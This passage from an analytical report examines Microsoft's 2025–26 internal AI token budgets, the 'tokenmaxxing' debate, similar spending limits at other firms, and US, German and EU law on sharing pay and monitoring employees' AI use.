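If there really is no link, or only a weak one, several explanations are possible.

Managers may ignore AI use and reward only results. Two people with equal results would then get equal rewards, whatever their AI bills. This fits Microsoft's public position, but it is not a full explanation, because heavy users would still earn more if AI improved their results.

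AI use beyond a modest amount may not improve results. If so, heavy and light users would complete similar amounts of useful work, and cutting token budgets would do little harm. 404 Media notes that AI has become more expensive to use, but productivity has not always risen to match. Some Microsoft workers write in an open letter, quoted in *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026), that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse". The letter is good evidence of discontent but weaker evidence about productivity, because people who sign a protest are unlikely to be typical and it is hard to judge one's own output.

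Peer feedback is one example of AI use that brought little benefit. Until August 2026, Microsoft employees could request comments from colleagues through a tool called Perspectives, and their managers saw the replies. Merrill Fernando, a former employee, recalls 20 to 30 requests every six months, each of which took about an hour to answer (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Scraps Its Internal Feedback Tool Perspectives*). In recent years, Fernando says, "everyone just started using AI and Copilot to generate the feedback", and it mostly lost its meaning. AI may have saved each person 20 hours or more every half-year, but the feedback was of little use to the colleagues and managers who read it.

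Another possibility is that AI improves results but rewards don't follow within a year. A manager may want to see two good years before proposing a promotion, or may have no money left for larger bonuses. If AI makes a whole team faster, its manager may also come to expect the new pace, and the team members' ratings relative to each other would stay much the same. If this explanation is right, people who used AI heavily and well in 2025–26 should start to get better rewards in 2027 or 2028.

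Pay can also be slow to reflect a drop in output. *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an online comment from a former level 63 employee who did very little work in their last six months at Microsoft and wondered why the company paid them "so handsomely" for it. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but most people who have worked in a large organisation will find it believable.

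Heavy users may also differ from light users in ways that hide a benefit from AI. An engineer who is struggling with a job may run an agent over and over, while a more skilled colleague solves the same problem in a few steps. Someone worried about a poor rating may use more AI to look engaged. In both cases, high AI spending would go with modest rewards, even if AI helped everyone who used it.

The sheet can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no column for output. A correlation near zero is also weak evidence that AI is useless. Suppose AI use has a correlation of 0.3 with output, output has a correlation of 0.4 with rewards, and AI use affects rewards only through output. The correlation between AI use and rewards would then be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If August's use predicts rewards only half as well as the full year's use, the correlation falls to 0.06, which a test on 350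 people would detect about one time in five. Business Insider's result is therefore roughly what to expect even if AI makes Microsoft's engineers noticeably more productive and the company rewards them for it.

A better test would compare people in the same division and at the same level, using their AI spending from July 2025 to June 2026 and some record of what they produced. Microsoft probably has most of this data. Even then, better engineers may choose to use more AI, so the most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that gave randomly chosen engineers a larger token budget and followed their work and rewards for two or three years. Contributors to next year's pay sheet could improve the data a little by entering their AI spending for the whole financial year instead of the latest 28 days.

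## How Microsoft went from promoting AI use to budgeting it

In June 2025, a Microsoft division president told managers that using AI was "no longer optional". The company then gave thousands of employees licences for a rival company's coding agent, cancelled most of them and set AI budgets for its divisions. In August 2026, another executive told engineers that the aim was not to use as much AI as possible.

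### Claude Code arrives and leaves

Microsoft opened Claude Code to thousands of its employees in December 2025 and encouraged designers and product managers, as well as engineers, to try it. *Microsoft pushes Claude Code internally while selling GitHub Copilot externally*, an article on the small technology news site The Biggish, names CoreAI and Experiences and Devices as the divisions involved. Microsoft expected software engineers in those divisions to use both Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot and to say how they compared.

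The experiment lasted about half a year. In May 2026 the journalist Tom Warren described a memo from Rajesh Jha, the executive vice-president in charge of Experiences and Devices. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft “Winding Down” Claude Code Use Internally*, which relays the story, the division was preparing to stop using Claude Code by 30 June, the last day of Microsoft's financial year, and was steering its engineers to Copilot CLI.

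Outlets disagree about how many licences Microsoft cancelled. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* gives 30 June as the end date for all employee licences. Angelo writes that Microsoft cancelled most direct licences, while TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports cancellations only in the Experiences and Devices division, which lost most of its licences. TNW's version has the best support, because Jha ran only that division.

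In the memo, Jha gave a non-financial reason. Microsoft had offered both tools to learn quickly and test them on real engineering work, and Copilot CLI had turned out to be "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". Reporters added a financial explanation. Windows Report points out that cancelling licences at the end of the financial year could lower operating costs, and Angelo argues that Claude Code had become too popular for Microsoft to keep paying for it.

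The date fits either explanation, since companies often end contracts with the financial year. Stronger evidence is that Anthropic's models remained available in Copilot CLI, so engineers could keep running up a Claude bill after the deadline. If the price of Claude had been Microsoft's main worry, it would probably have restricted the models and not just the tool. The simpler explanation is that Microsoft wanted its engineers to use and improve its own product, though it may also have paid less for Claude through GitHub than under the direct licences. Microsoft still planned to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic was still committed to buying $30 billion of computing on Azure.

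Whatever the motive, the change moved much of the engineers' AI use into a billing system that Microsoft owns. After GitHub started charging for Copilot by the token on 1 June, Microsoft could use that one system to count an engineer's tokens, choose Copilot's default model and set a budget.

Microsoft also restricted models that summer for reasons other than cost. In June it barred employees from using the newly launched Claude Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot. Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic kept users' inputs to that model for 30 days and kept flagged inputs for up to two years. Employees could still use Claude models for which Anthropic kept no data.

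### Signs of concern before July

At an investor conference in March 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled asking "why are we spending so many tokens on all this?" Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026) reports that he suggested having AI models call ordinary software tools for work that those tools do more cheaply.

He went further in June, on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. Asked how much tokenmaxxing went on at Microsoft, he answered "a lot" and admitted he found it addictive himself. He advised staff, "Don't use frontier models for non-frontier problems," but announced no limit. Windows Central reports that he also recommended Copilot's Auto Mode, which picks a model to suit the task.

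Microsoft was also worried about AI costs in its products. On 7 July Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the company's AI strategy who described growing concern over the price of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. Microsoft had moved tens of thousands of prompts in programs such as Excel and Outlook to its own MAI models to save money, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report (2026). That was a small fraction of the many millions of prompts Copilot handles each week.

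### The August memo and the controls it described

404 Media made Jay Parikh's memo public on 4 August. "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for," he wrote, promising to manage token spending "with the same discipline we apply to every other critical resource". He also named GPT-5.6 as the new default model. Microsoft's divisions had had an "AI token budget target" since July, according to internal Copilot guidelines linked in the memo.

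With the earlier restrictions, this made five controls:

| Control | From | Effect | What employees could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of most Claude Code licences in Experiences and Devices | 30 June | Removed a tool | Use Claude models in Copilot CLI |
| Block on Claude Fable 5 | June | Removed a model from internal Copilot | Use Claude models without data retention |
| Budget targets | July | Planned an amount for each division | Spend without a published personal target |
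| Display of personal AI spend | August or earlier | Showed employees their own totals | Use as much as before |
| Default model | August | Started Copilot on GPT-5.6 Sol | Switch to another model |

Only the two June measures took something away. The other three work through information, habit and whatever pressure a division's managers choose to apply.

A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that GPT-5.6 Sol was the default model in the company's internal use of GitHub Copilot. Microsoft has confirmed the budget targets less clearly, and the account of them relies on guidelines that 404 Media obtained.

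### Cap or target

News reports describe the July budgets in terms that imply different rules. 404 Media writes of "new limits to how much its engineers can spend", and TNW of a "spending cap" for every division. *Microsoft ограничивает использование ИИ-инструментов сотрудниками* (Открытые системы, 2026), from a Russian trade publisher, describes a strictly fixed pool of tokens for each division, which Microsoft would later raise or lower as needs changed. The Chinese article *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负* (听雨, 2026) warns in its headline that anyone who exceeds the limit must bear the consequences, but its text describes no such rule.

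The guidelines use the word "target", and since all these accounts ultimately depend on the guidelines, that wording is more trustworthy than a reporter's paraphrase. A cap would stop use when the money runs out, whereas a target lets work continue but requires somebody to explain the overrun. Microsoft could turn the target into a cap without building anything new, because GitHub's billing system can enforce a hard stop, but none of the August coverage describes an engineer losing access to Copilot because a division had run out of money.

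The guidelines set no amount for individuals. They say there is "no target spend value being shared at this time", which could mean either that Microsoft had no figure or that it had one it chose not to share. An engineer who spends $6,000 a month on AI and reads in the guidelines that many colleagues stay within a few thousand will probably take it as a hint to spend less.

Division budgets also affect individuals very unequally. Under the earlier lognormal estimate from the spreadsheet, the heaviest-spending tenth of contributors accounts for about 60% of the total. If a division's spending is distributed in the same way and it has to save 20%, its head can cut that tenth's use by a third and leave everyone else alone. Saving the same amount from everyone else would require halving their use.

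### A "cheaper" model at the top of its range

TechRadar, TNW and ITPro all describe the new default, Sol, as cheaper, though it is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models. GitHub recommends Sol for complex reasoning and long agent jobs, and calls the mid-sized Terra "the balanced default". A company trying only to lower its token prices would have chosen Luna or Terra.

When the memo came out, Sol cost about 7% more than Claude Opus 5 at list price, assuming the same mostly cached mix of tokens as earlier. It remained more expensive until OpenAI cut Sol's price later that month.

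Parikh wrote in the memo that moving more work to OpenAI's models would "get greater value from our token investment". IT之家's *微软要求开发人员优先使用OpenAI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report of 5 August, links this to the intellectual property rights that Microsoft gained by investing early in OpenAI. CNBC's own summary line, reproduced in WorldPing's *Microsoft AI exec tells developers to default to OpenAI's top model*, does the same. Since Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines but buys Claude from outside, Sol was probably cheaper for Microsoft even when its list price was higher.

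Another possibility is that Sol finishes a job with fewer tokens. Landymore calls it "less token-hungry", and IDM reports that OpenAI advertises the GPT-5.6 series as giving "more useful work from every token". OpenAI sells the models, so its slogan is poor evidence by itself. But at early August's list prices, Sol would need only about 6% fewer tokens than Opus 5 to cost the same per job, and differences of that size between models are common.

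If the spreadsheet's AI column uses list prices, the switch could even have raised some entries slightly while it lowered Microsoft's real costs.

The spokesperson told CNBC that engineers could switch from the default to other models at any time, and that Microsoft regularly updates the defaults in its internal tools to balance performance and efficient use of resources. Parikh asked his CoreAI staff to stay with Sol in the great majority of cases, according to IT之家, and said the division would change the default as models and products developed. His request applied only to CoreAI, though some journalists have described it as a company-wide rule.

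### Tighter limits in the autumn

The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported much larger numbers on 6 October. Earlier in the year, Microsoft executives had projected that internal use of Anthropic's technology would cost at least $1 billion a year. The company had since cut the planned amount by more than a third, according to *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026), a summary of the report by the Chinese financial newswire 新浪财经. According to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, the $1 billion would have covered Claude Code, Claude models inside Copilot, and Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model.

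Spending of $1 billion a year is about $345 per Microsoft employee every 28 days. That is more for one supplier's models than the spreadsheet's median for all models. The executives' projection is better evidence of the size of Microsoft's AI bill than the spreadsheet is, though it was made before the cuts.

The October report also described individual limits in the Cloud and AI division, which has more than 60,000 employees. The division had let each employee use up to $100,000 of AI a month, but had recently lowered the limit to about $10,000 in most cases. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, and Parikh were among the executives who told staff to use models carefully for coding, to prefer models from developers other than Anthropic, and to monitor their teams' consumption. One current employee said executives could now see how much AI each person used each day and which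 models they used in Copilot.

These limits can coexist with the August guidelines because they serve a different purpose. The guidelines give the rough amount Microsoft expects people to spend, while a limit of $100,000 catches an agent that has run out of control. That figure was too high to plan a budget around. Even at the new, lower limit, Cloud and AI would have spent $600 million in a month if all 60,000 people had used it in full.

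A rough calculation shows how much the effects of such limits differ. It assumes that people spend as the spreadsheet's contributors seem to have done, with a median of $326 a month and the spread estimated earlier, and that anyone who would otherwise exceed the limit spends exactly that amount.

| Monthly limit per person | People affected | Reduction in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | about 1 in 9,000 | less than 1% |
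| $10,000 | about 1 in 75 | 13% |
| $1,500 | about 1 in 6 | about half |

The old limit would have affected about seven people in Cloud and AI, and the new one about 800. Both estimates are probably too high, since not everyone in the division uses as much AI as the volunteers did. The highest entry for Cloud and AI in August, $15,000, would exceed the new limit unless the employee who reported it had an exception.

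新浪财经 reported that engineers complained about the cut because they could no longer use the models freely. Median spending was a few hundred dollars a month, so most of them would never come near $10,000. The complaints may have come from the few who did, or from people who minded that executives were watching. Microsoft's spokesperson again said that engineers could still choose other models.

In November Microsoft made a similar case to its customers at its Ignite conference. It promoted software that sends each request to a suitable model, and affordable models for particular tasks, including a new coding model called MAI Code 2. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, interprets this as a bet that programming teams need affordable models more than the best one for every job. Microsoft's sales pitch included no figures on its own budgets,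 but advising customers to economise gave the company an obvious reason to do the same.

### The $28,000 entry did not start the crackdown

Headlines in late August reversed the order of events. TechRadar's headline on 27 August was "Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000". In Gadget Review's *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days*, Edison goes further, writing in the summary that the spending prompted the token budgets and the switch to Sol. Landymore thinks it "perhaps no coincidence" that a crackdown had recently begun, although the same article dates the memo to early August.

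Coverage of the spreadsheet could not have caused the budgets or the memo. The budgets had been in place since July, and the memo was public by 4 August, about three weeks before the spreadsheet's contents reached the press.

The $28,000 is unlikely to have influenced the budgets, even if managers saw it in the company's own records before any reporter did. Employees usually learn their rewards in August, so the contributor probably looked up the total between 1 and 24 August, which means the 28-day window began between 5 and 28 July. Microsoft's financial year starts on 1 July, and a company normally plans a year's budgets before the year begins.

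The dates are less decisive for the memo, because Parikh could have seen spending figures for a period that ended on 1 August. The amounts still make the top spender's $28,000 an unlikely cause. At $1 billion a year, Microsoft would spend about $77 million on Anthropic's technology alone in 28 days, roughly 2,700 times as much. Cloud and AI allowed its own people more than three times the $28,000 per month, although no outlet has reported what limit applied in Customer and Partner Solutions, where the top spender worked. Nadella had also been complaining about token use since March. No published account cites a document or a person connecting this employee to the budgets, so Microsoft was more likely reacting to its total bill.

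### Why measuring AI use encourages tokenmaxxing

Anyone can visibly raise their token count within minutes, while the value of an engineer's work may take months to become clear and usually depends on colleagues too. If managers look at token counts, the easiest way for an employee to look productive is to use more tokens. The employee does not pay for them, and using them takes only a little time.

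An employee could inflate their AI spending with little effort. At the prices worked out earlier, a 40-step agent job costs $2.96 on Sol. Running five pointless jobs like this each working day would add $296 over 28 days, enough to double the median contributor's total, and starting them might take five minutes a day.

A ranking can also penalise good practice. Suppose an engineer splits an 80-step job into two independent halves and restarts the agent for the second, so that it doesn't have to reread the first. The same work then takes 6.3 million input tokens instead of 11.1 million and costs Microsoft $5.92 instead of $8.22, but the engineer would get credit for 43% fewer input tokens on a ranking.

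The best-known such ranking is Claudeonomics, which a Meta employee built. It covered Meta's staff of more than 85,000 and listed the 250 heaviest users. According to 听雨, it gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Management did not create the ranking, so it also shows that colleagues will compete over a visible number without being told to. But Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, so employees also had a practical reason to care about their position.

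Amazon's KiroRank scored employees by how much they used Kiro, the company's AI development platform. In May 2026 some employees had agents do unnecessary or nearly worthless tasks to raise their scores, and Amazon closed the ranking at the end of that month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of using it. Of the cases at these companies, this is the clearest evidence of employees tokenmaxxing because their use was measured, since they changed how they worked to improve their scores.

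Executives at other companies encouraged the idea that high AI spending was good in itself. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia makes the chips that produce the tokens, so it gains if other employers adopt that standard.

There is some evidence of the practice inside Microsoft, but not enough to tell whether pointless prompts made up 2% of the company's token use or 30%. Nadella's "a lot" comes from the most senior source, though he may have meant heavy or careless use rather than attempts to impress anyone. Windows Central defines tokenmaxxing as measuring productivity by tokens, which is something managers do, not employees. The account of the engineer who told Gergely about using tokens needlessly fits the stricter meaning exactly, and the company did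 have an internal ranking of its heaviest users. Parikh is also unlikely to have written the memo unless he thought the problem existed.

### Spending limits at Uber, Meta and other companies

Uber ranked its teams by their use of AI coding tools and encouraged them to use more before it overran its 2026 budget for the tools. In April, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had spent the year's budget in four months, which is three times the planned rate. By June, Uber had introduced a monthly cap of $1,500. About one in six of Microsoft's contributors would have reached that cap, according to the estimate above.

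The overrun does not show how much of the use was pointless. Engineers may have found the tools more useful than the finance department expected, or switched from code completion to agents halfway through the period. A ranking could have increased use further in either case. TechRadar also counts a $1.8 million Amazon project as tokenmaxxing. The project used Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings and went far over budget, but nobody involved seems to have been competing for a place on a ranking, so it is better described as an ordinary cost overrun.

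The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in 2026 to about 30,000 by October, mostly because the company steered them to Muse Code, its own rival product, and to an internal tool named MetaCode. As with Microsoft's similar move to Copilot CLI, the aim could have been to promote the company's own product or to cut its bills.

Other companies acted in the same months. Accenture told its staff in June to use less AI for basic tasks. TNW says that AT&T and Walmart began to cap or throttle employees' AI spending, and that Adobe, Atlassian and Citi introduced throttling or let people see their costs. Only 11% of nearly 400 businesses could forecast their AI spending accurately, according to a survey reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited by Kanchwala. Microsoft was late to impose limits, and the similar timing at so many companies suggests that agents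 and token billing were the cause more than anything particular to Microsoft's staff.

Such heavy spending is still unusual outside companies like these. Kanchwala cites an index from Ramp, which sells expense software, in which the median US business spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July 2026. Among the top 1% of businesses, the median was $7,400. The Microsoft spreadsheet's median is about 25 times the overall US median, but its estimated mean of around $1,000 is far below the median for the top 1%.

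### Whether budgets push people to use too little

Microsoft employees objected as soon as the new policy became known. The person who gave the memo to 404 Media called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft could not afford to let its staff use its AI products without limits. Another, quoted by 听雨, asked how ordinary customers were supposed to afford AI if a company that hosts it had to worry about the cost.

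The budgets are weak evidence that Microsoft could not afford the tokens. It had just reported quarterly revenue and profit above Wall Street's expectations, and in the financial year that ended in June it took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI alone. A rich company can still refuse to pay for something it thinks isn't worth the price. The question about customers is a better one, because many of them pay full price and have smaller profits.

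A stronger worry is that under budgets, employees who once feared using too few tokens might now fear using too many, and avoid jobs for which AI would be worth the money. It is also easy to lose money by choosing a small model to save tokens. The 40-step job costs about 12 cents on Luna, which is $2.84 less than on Sol. An engineer on $200,000 a year earns that much in 1.8 minutes, so if Luna's answer takes two minutes longer to check or correct, Microsoft loses money.

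Division budgets could also encourage waste at the end of the fiscal year. If Microsoft bases next year's target on this year's spending, a division with money left in June has a reason to spend it. Nobody has reported this happening, and the budgets had existed for only five months by December.

Parikh anticipated the objection that the memo was simply an order to use less AI. "We are not optimizing for fewer tokens," he wrote, and said the aim was more impact per token. He also said that the company remained "AI-first" and would adjust its policy as models and products changed. His answer is sensible, but aiming for more impact per token, if taken literally, can still lead people to use too little AI.

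Suppose one agent job costs $10 and saves $1,000 of work, and another costs $50 and saves $200. Doing only the first gives $100 of value per dollar of tokens, while doing both gives $20. The second job is still worth doing because it raises the net gain from $990 to $1,140. An engineer trying to maximize impact per token would skip it and cost Microsoft $150.

Nadella's rule from June avoids this mistake. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*, he said the gain in productivity had to match "the marginal cost of the token", meaning the cost of using one more. An engineer who followed this rule would do both jobs and stop only when the next one saved less than it cost. The rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate what a job saves before running it, whereas the tracking tool gives the cost to the cent.

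Managers face the same difficulty. Since the autumn, executives at Microsoft have been able to check an employee's token use every day, but they have no comparable tool for measuring what the tokens achieved. Parikh can ask for impact, and many managers will try to judge it fairly. But when a division is over its target, the manager knows exactly who spent the most and has only a rough idea of who spent it well, so some productive heavy users will probably lose part of their budget along with the wasteful ones.

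## The law on sharing pay and tracking AI use

US law protects most employees who compare their pay with colleagues, but no known ruling has decided whether it also protects comparing what they spend on AI. In the European Union, the tool behind the AI figures raises more legal questions than the spreadsheet.

### Who may share pay in the United States

The main federal protection is section 7 of the *National Labor Relations Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1935. It gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" those who do. Filling in a shared sheet to help colleagues spot underpayment easily counts as acting together for mutual aid.

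The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. According to its general counsel's page *Your Right to Discuss Wages*, the right covers conversations with the media and the public, so giving the pay columns to Business Insider was probably lawful too. An employer may not punish employees for discussing wages, interrogate them about it or put them under surveillance for it, so Microsoft would take a legal risk if it questioned staff about who filled in the sheet. The page is guidance that the Board itself has not approved.

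The Act excludes supervisors, defined as people with authority to hire, promote, reward or discipline others, or to recommend such action effectively, using independent judgment. A Microsoft manager whose bonus recommendations are usually accepted would very likely count as one. Level alone doesn't decide who is a supervisor, so a level 63 manager with a small team may lose protection that a level 67 engineer with nobody to manage keeps. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Aerospace* (1974) that the Act also excludes managerial employees, who shape company policy, so very senior people can lose protection even if they aren't supervisors.

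Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, fills much of this gap. Under the *Washington Equal Pay and Opportunities Act*, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for "inquiring about, disclosing, comparing, or otherwise discussing" their own wages or anyone else's. The act makes no exception for supervisors. An employer may bar people whose essential duties give them access to others' pay, such as payroll staff, from sharing that information, but they can still disclose their own pay.

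An employee can complain to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, whose policy *Equal Pay and Opportunities Act* (2022) also covers benefits. If the complaint succeeds and the two sides don't settle, the department can order the employer to pay the employee's actual loss, plus an equal amount or $5,000, whichever is greater, and interest of 1% a month on the pay owed. Someone who lost a $20,000 bonus for sharing their salary could receive $40,000 plus interest.

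A supervisor in a state without such a law has less protection. J. J. Keller's *Salary and benefit discussions among employees* mentions a separate 2016 rule for federal contractors' staff, but that rule depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Employees' legal protection also depends on where they store the file. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), described in *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*, the NLRB held that employees have no general right to use their employer's email and other computer systems for such discussions. The employer must not single out protected discussions, and the Board made an exception for workplaces where employees have no other reasonable way to communicate. In October 2026, the NLRB upheld Tesla's restrictions on the use of its technology, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule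 Row*. Microsoft could therefore probably ban all private spreadsheets from its own systems, but probably couldn't ban only those about pay. No outlet has reported where employees kept the 2026 sheet, though keeping it in a private account would avoid the problem.

### Whether the AI column has the same protection

Washington's law probably doesn't protect contributors who fill in the AI column. The legislature defined compensation as wages and benefits an employer provides to an employee, and AI spending is a cost of doing the job, like the price of a work laptop. A contributor would have to rely on federal law, which protects discussion of more than pay.

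*Union and Protected Concerted Activity*, a US Department of Labor guide for employers, lists conversations about "other working conditions" as protected, including conversations with reporters. There is a good case for counting AI spending as a working condition if it can affect how managers treat an employee. In 2025 a Microsoft division president told managers to consider AI use when assessing staff, and by October 2026 one division had set monthly limits for individuals. These employees have much the same reason to compare AI totals as factory workers have to compare production quotas.

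A settlement with Apple gives this argument some support. In October 2021, a former employee filed a charge over Apple's confidentiality rules, and the NLRB's case record shows a settlement on 4 April 2025. In the resulting *Notice to Employees*, Apple stated that its definition of confidential information "does not include wages, hours, and working conditions". Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025) reports that the change applied to employees nationwide. But the settlement doesn't bind Microsoft as precedent, and nobody in the case had to decide whether a computing bill is a working condition.

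Microsoft could reply that the figure is ordinary cost data, since its spokesperson said in 2025 that there was no formal review of anyone's AI use. It could also point out that the Department of Labor accepts that employers may keep trade secrets confidential, and distinguishes between discussing information and disclosing it from the company's files. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it could add that a competitor might learn something from how much AI Microsoft's own engineers use.

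Two cases about Flex Frac, a Texas trucking company, show how both arguments can succeed. The Fifth Circuit's *Flex Frac Logistics* records that employees had to sign a confidentiality clause covering "our financial information, including costs". The federal appeals court upheld the NLRB's finding that the policy "stymied employee discussions of wages". But in May 2014, the Board ruled that the company had lawfully fired an employee for deliberately breaking the same unlawful rule. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, explains that the company wanted to protect the rates it charged its clients. A broad ban on sharing costs can thus be illegal even though an employee has no right to reveal a particular commercial figure.

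Legal protection for sharing pay data can depend as much on where the data came from as on what it is about. In *Texas Instruments* (1981), the First Circuit sided with a company that had dismissed employees for distributing wage-survey data it had classified as strictly private. J. J. Keller cites *Brookshire Grocery* (1990) to show that employees can lose protection if they take pay data from files they know are off-limits. But in a case that Littler describes, an employee was within his rights when he memorised colleagues' names from timecards to contact them about a union. The contributors to the Microsoft sheet copied their own totals from a tool that displayed them, which is closer to reading a timecard than to opening a restricted file.

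Employees have the better case, at least when someone shares a single total to find out how the company's tracking affects them. The total has no breakdown by model, and if it is based on list prices, it reveals nothing about what Microsoft pays its suppliers. Sharing an export of everyone's totals, or a screenshot showing negotiated prices, would be much harder to defend. The reason for sharing also matters. The column sits beside raises and bonuses, which suggests that employees are concerned with working conditions, but someone who posted a huge bill just to boast might not be seeking "mutual aid".

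The NLRB adopted a stricter test for company policies in *Stericycle* (2023), as the agency's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* describes. *A New NLRB Majority*, by the law firm Taft, explains that a rule is presumed unlawful if an economically dependent employee could reasonably read it as discouraging protected activity. In August 2026, Taft expected the new majority to relax this test. The following month, that majority overturned a precedent for the first time, on a different subject, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A looser test would make it easier for Microsoft to keep a broad confidentiality policy, although the Board cannot repeal section 7.

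### The German rule on monitoring tools

TNW pointed out that Microsoft would need a works agreement before using its tool in Germany. A works agreement is a contract between an employer and the works council, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say in introducing and using technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

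German courts read "intended" broadly. Since 1975 the Federal Labour Court has asked only whether a device is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it. In 2018 it applied the rule to an Excel spreadsheet of staff attendance and rejected the idea that everyday software was too trivial to be covered.

Applied to a tool that displays each person's AI spend, the test goes as follows:

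1. The workplace must have a works council. Without one, nobody can exercise this right, although data protection law still applies.
2. The tool must be a technical device. Software qualifies.
3. It must record or process information about behaviour or performance. A running total of AI use records behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether spending is a good measure of performance.
4. The employer must be able to link the information to a person. A total under an employee's name meets this condition.
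5. The tool must be suitable for monitoring. If managers or administrators can look up the totals, it is, even if they never do.

Microsoft would therefore need the council's agreement first, even for an early test that used real employees' data. If the two sides could not agree, a conciliation committee would decide, so the council could delay the tool and shape its rules but would have no absolute veto. It could ask, for example, that managers see an individual's total only after a runaway agent is suspected. Microsoft would still decide the size of a division's AI budget.

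The fifth step depends on whether the employer can see the data. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. Microsoft could hardly make this argument about GitHub Copilot, since its subsidiary GitHub keeps the billing records.

Showing managers only division totals would help less than one might expect:

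| What the system stores | What managers see | Council's agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A total for each person | Each person's total | Yes |
| A total for each person | Division totals only | Yes, if the employer can still retrieve the individual data |
| Division totals only | Division totals | Normally no |
| Team totals only | The total for a small team | Possibly |

In the second row, the system is still suitable for monitoring because the employer could change the display with a new access setting. The last row reflects Federal Labour Court decisions that extended the rule to group data if the pressure of being watched reaches each member. In a team of five with a shared token budget, everyone may soon work out who used most of it, which is hardly possible in a division of thousands.

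Even if Microsoft looked only at division totals, it might still need the works council's agreement to use Copilot, because Copilot's billing system can track each user. A works agreement may already cover Copilot, but no outlet has reported on one or on whether Microsoft uses the tracking tool in Germany.

### What EU data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the EU, whether or not a workplace has a works council. AI spend linked to an identifiable employee is personal data, so Microsoft would need a legal basis to collect it. Consent is a poor basis at work because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in controlling costs. It would then have to show that it needs individual figures to do so and that employees' interests don't outweigh its own.

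Necessity is the difficult part. A division's total is enough to check its budget, but not to find one agent that has been running all weekend. An alert that identifies a user only when their spending passes a high threshold could find that agent and be much less intrusive than a daily ranking of everyone.

The GDPR would also require Microsoft to tell employees why it collects the figures, who receives them and how long it keeps them. If it collected them to control costs, it could not simply start using them to set bonuses. Employees could request a copy of their data, and Microsoft would probably have to assess the risks in writing before tracking them systematically. Letting software cut someone's bonus based on token use, with no real human involvement, would very likely breach the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

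A works agreement cannot lower these standards. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2024, in a German case about an employer that had moved staff data into the cloud software Workday. Storing only division totals would largely take the data outside the GDPR, if nobody could trace the totals to individuals. Hiding individual totals from managers would reduce the intrusion, but the company would still be processing personal data.

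### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

In 2023 the EU adopted a directive that gives workers some of the pay information the Microsoft sheet tries to provide. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, workers can ask their employer for their own pay level and the average pay, broken down by sex, of people doing the same work or work of equal value. The employer must answer within two months. Job applicants are entitled to know the starting pay or its range, and employers may not ask what they earned before.

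Employers with at least 100 workers must also report their gender pay gaps, beginning in June 2027 for those with 150 or more. An employer must review its pay with workers' representatives if the gap in any category of workers is at least 5% and the employer neither justifies the gap nor corrects it within six months.

These averages would come from payroll and cover everybody in the category, so they would avoid the self-selection that weakens the Microsoft figures. But a voluntary sheet lists individual raises and stock awards, which can show a wide spread that an average hides. The directive gives workers no right to see colleagues' AI totals, since AI spend isn't pay. It also doesn't help the contributors to the 2026 sheet, who all worked in the United States.

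Governments were slow to put the directive into force. By the end of 2025, Poland and Malta had enacted parts of it. The Netherlands had announced that it would miss the deadline and aim for January 2027, and Germany had only an expert commission's recommendations.

A directive binds governments and generally can't be enforced directly against a private employer, so a Microsoft employee in a country that hasn't yet passed the necessary law can't demand the averages just because the deadline has passed. Germany has had a narrower law since 2017. In workplaces with more than 200 employees, it lets people ask for the median pay of colleagues of the other sex who do comparable work, if there are at least six such colleagues.
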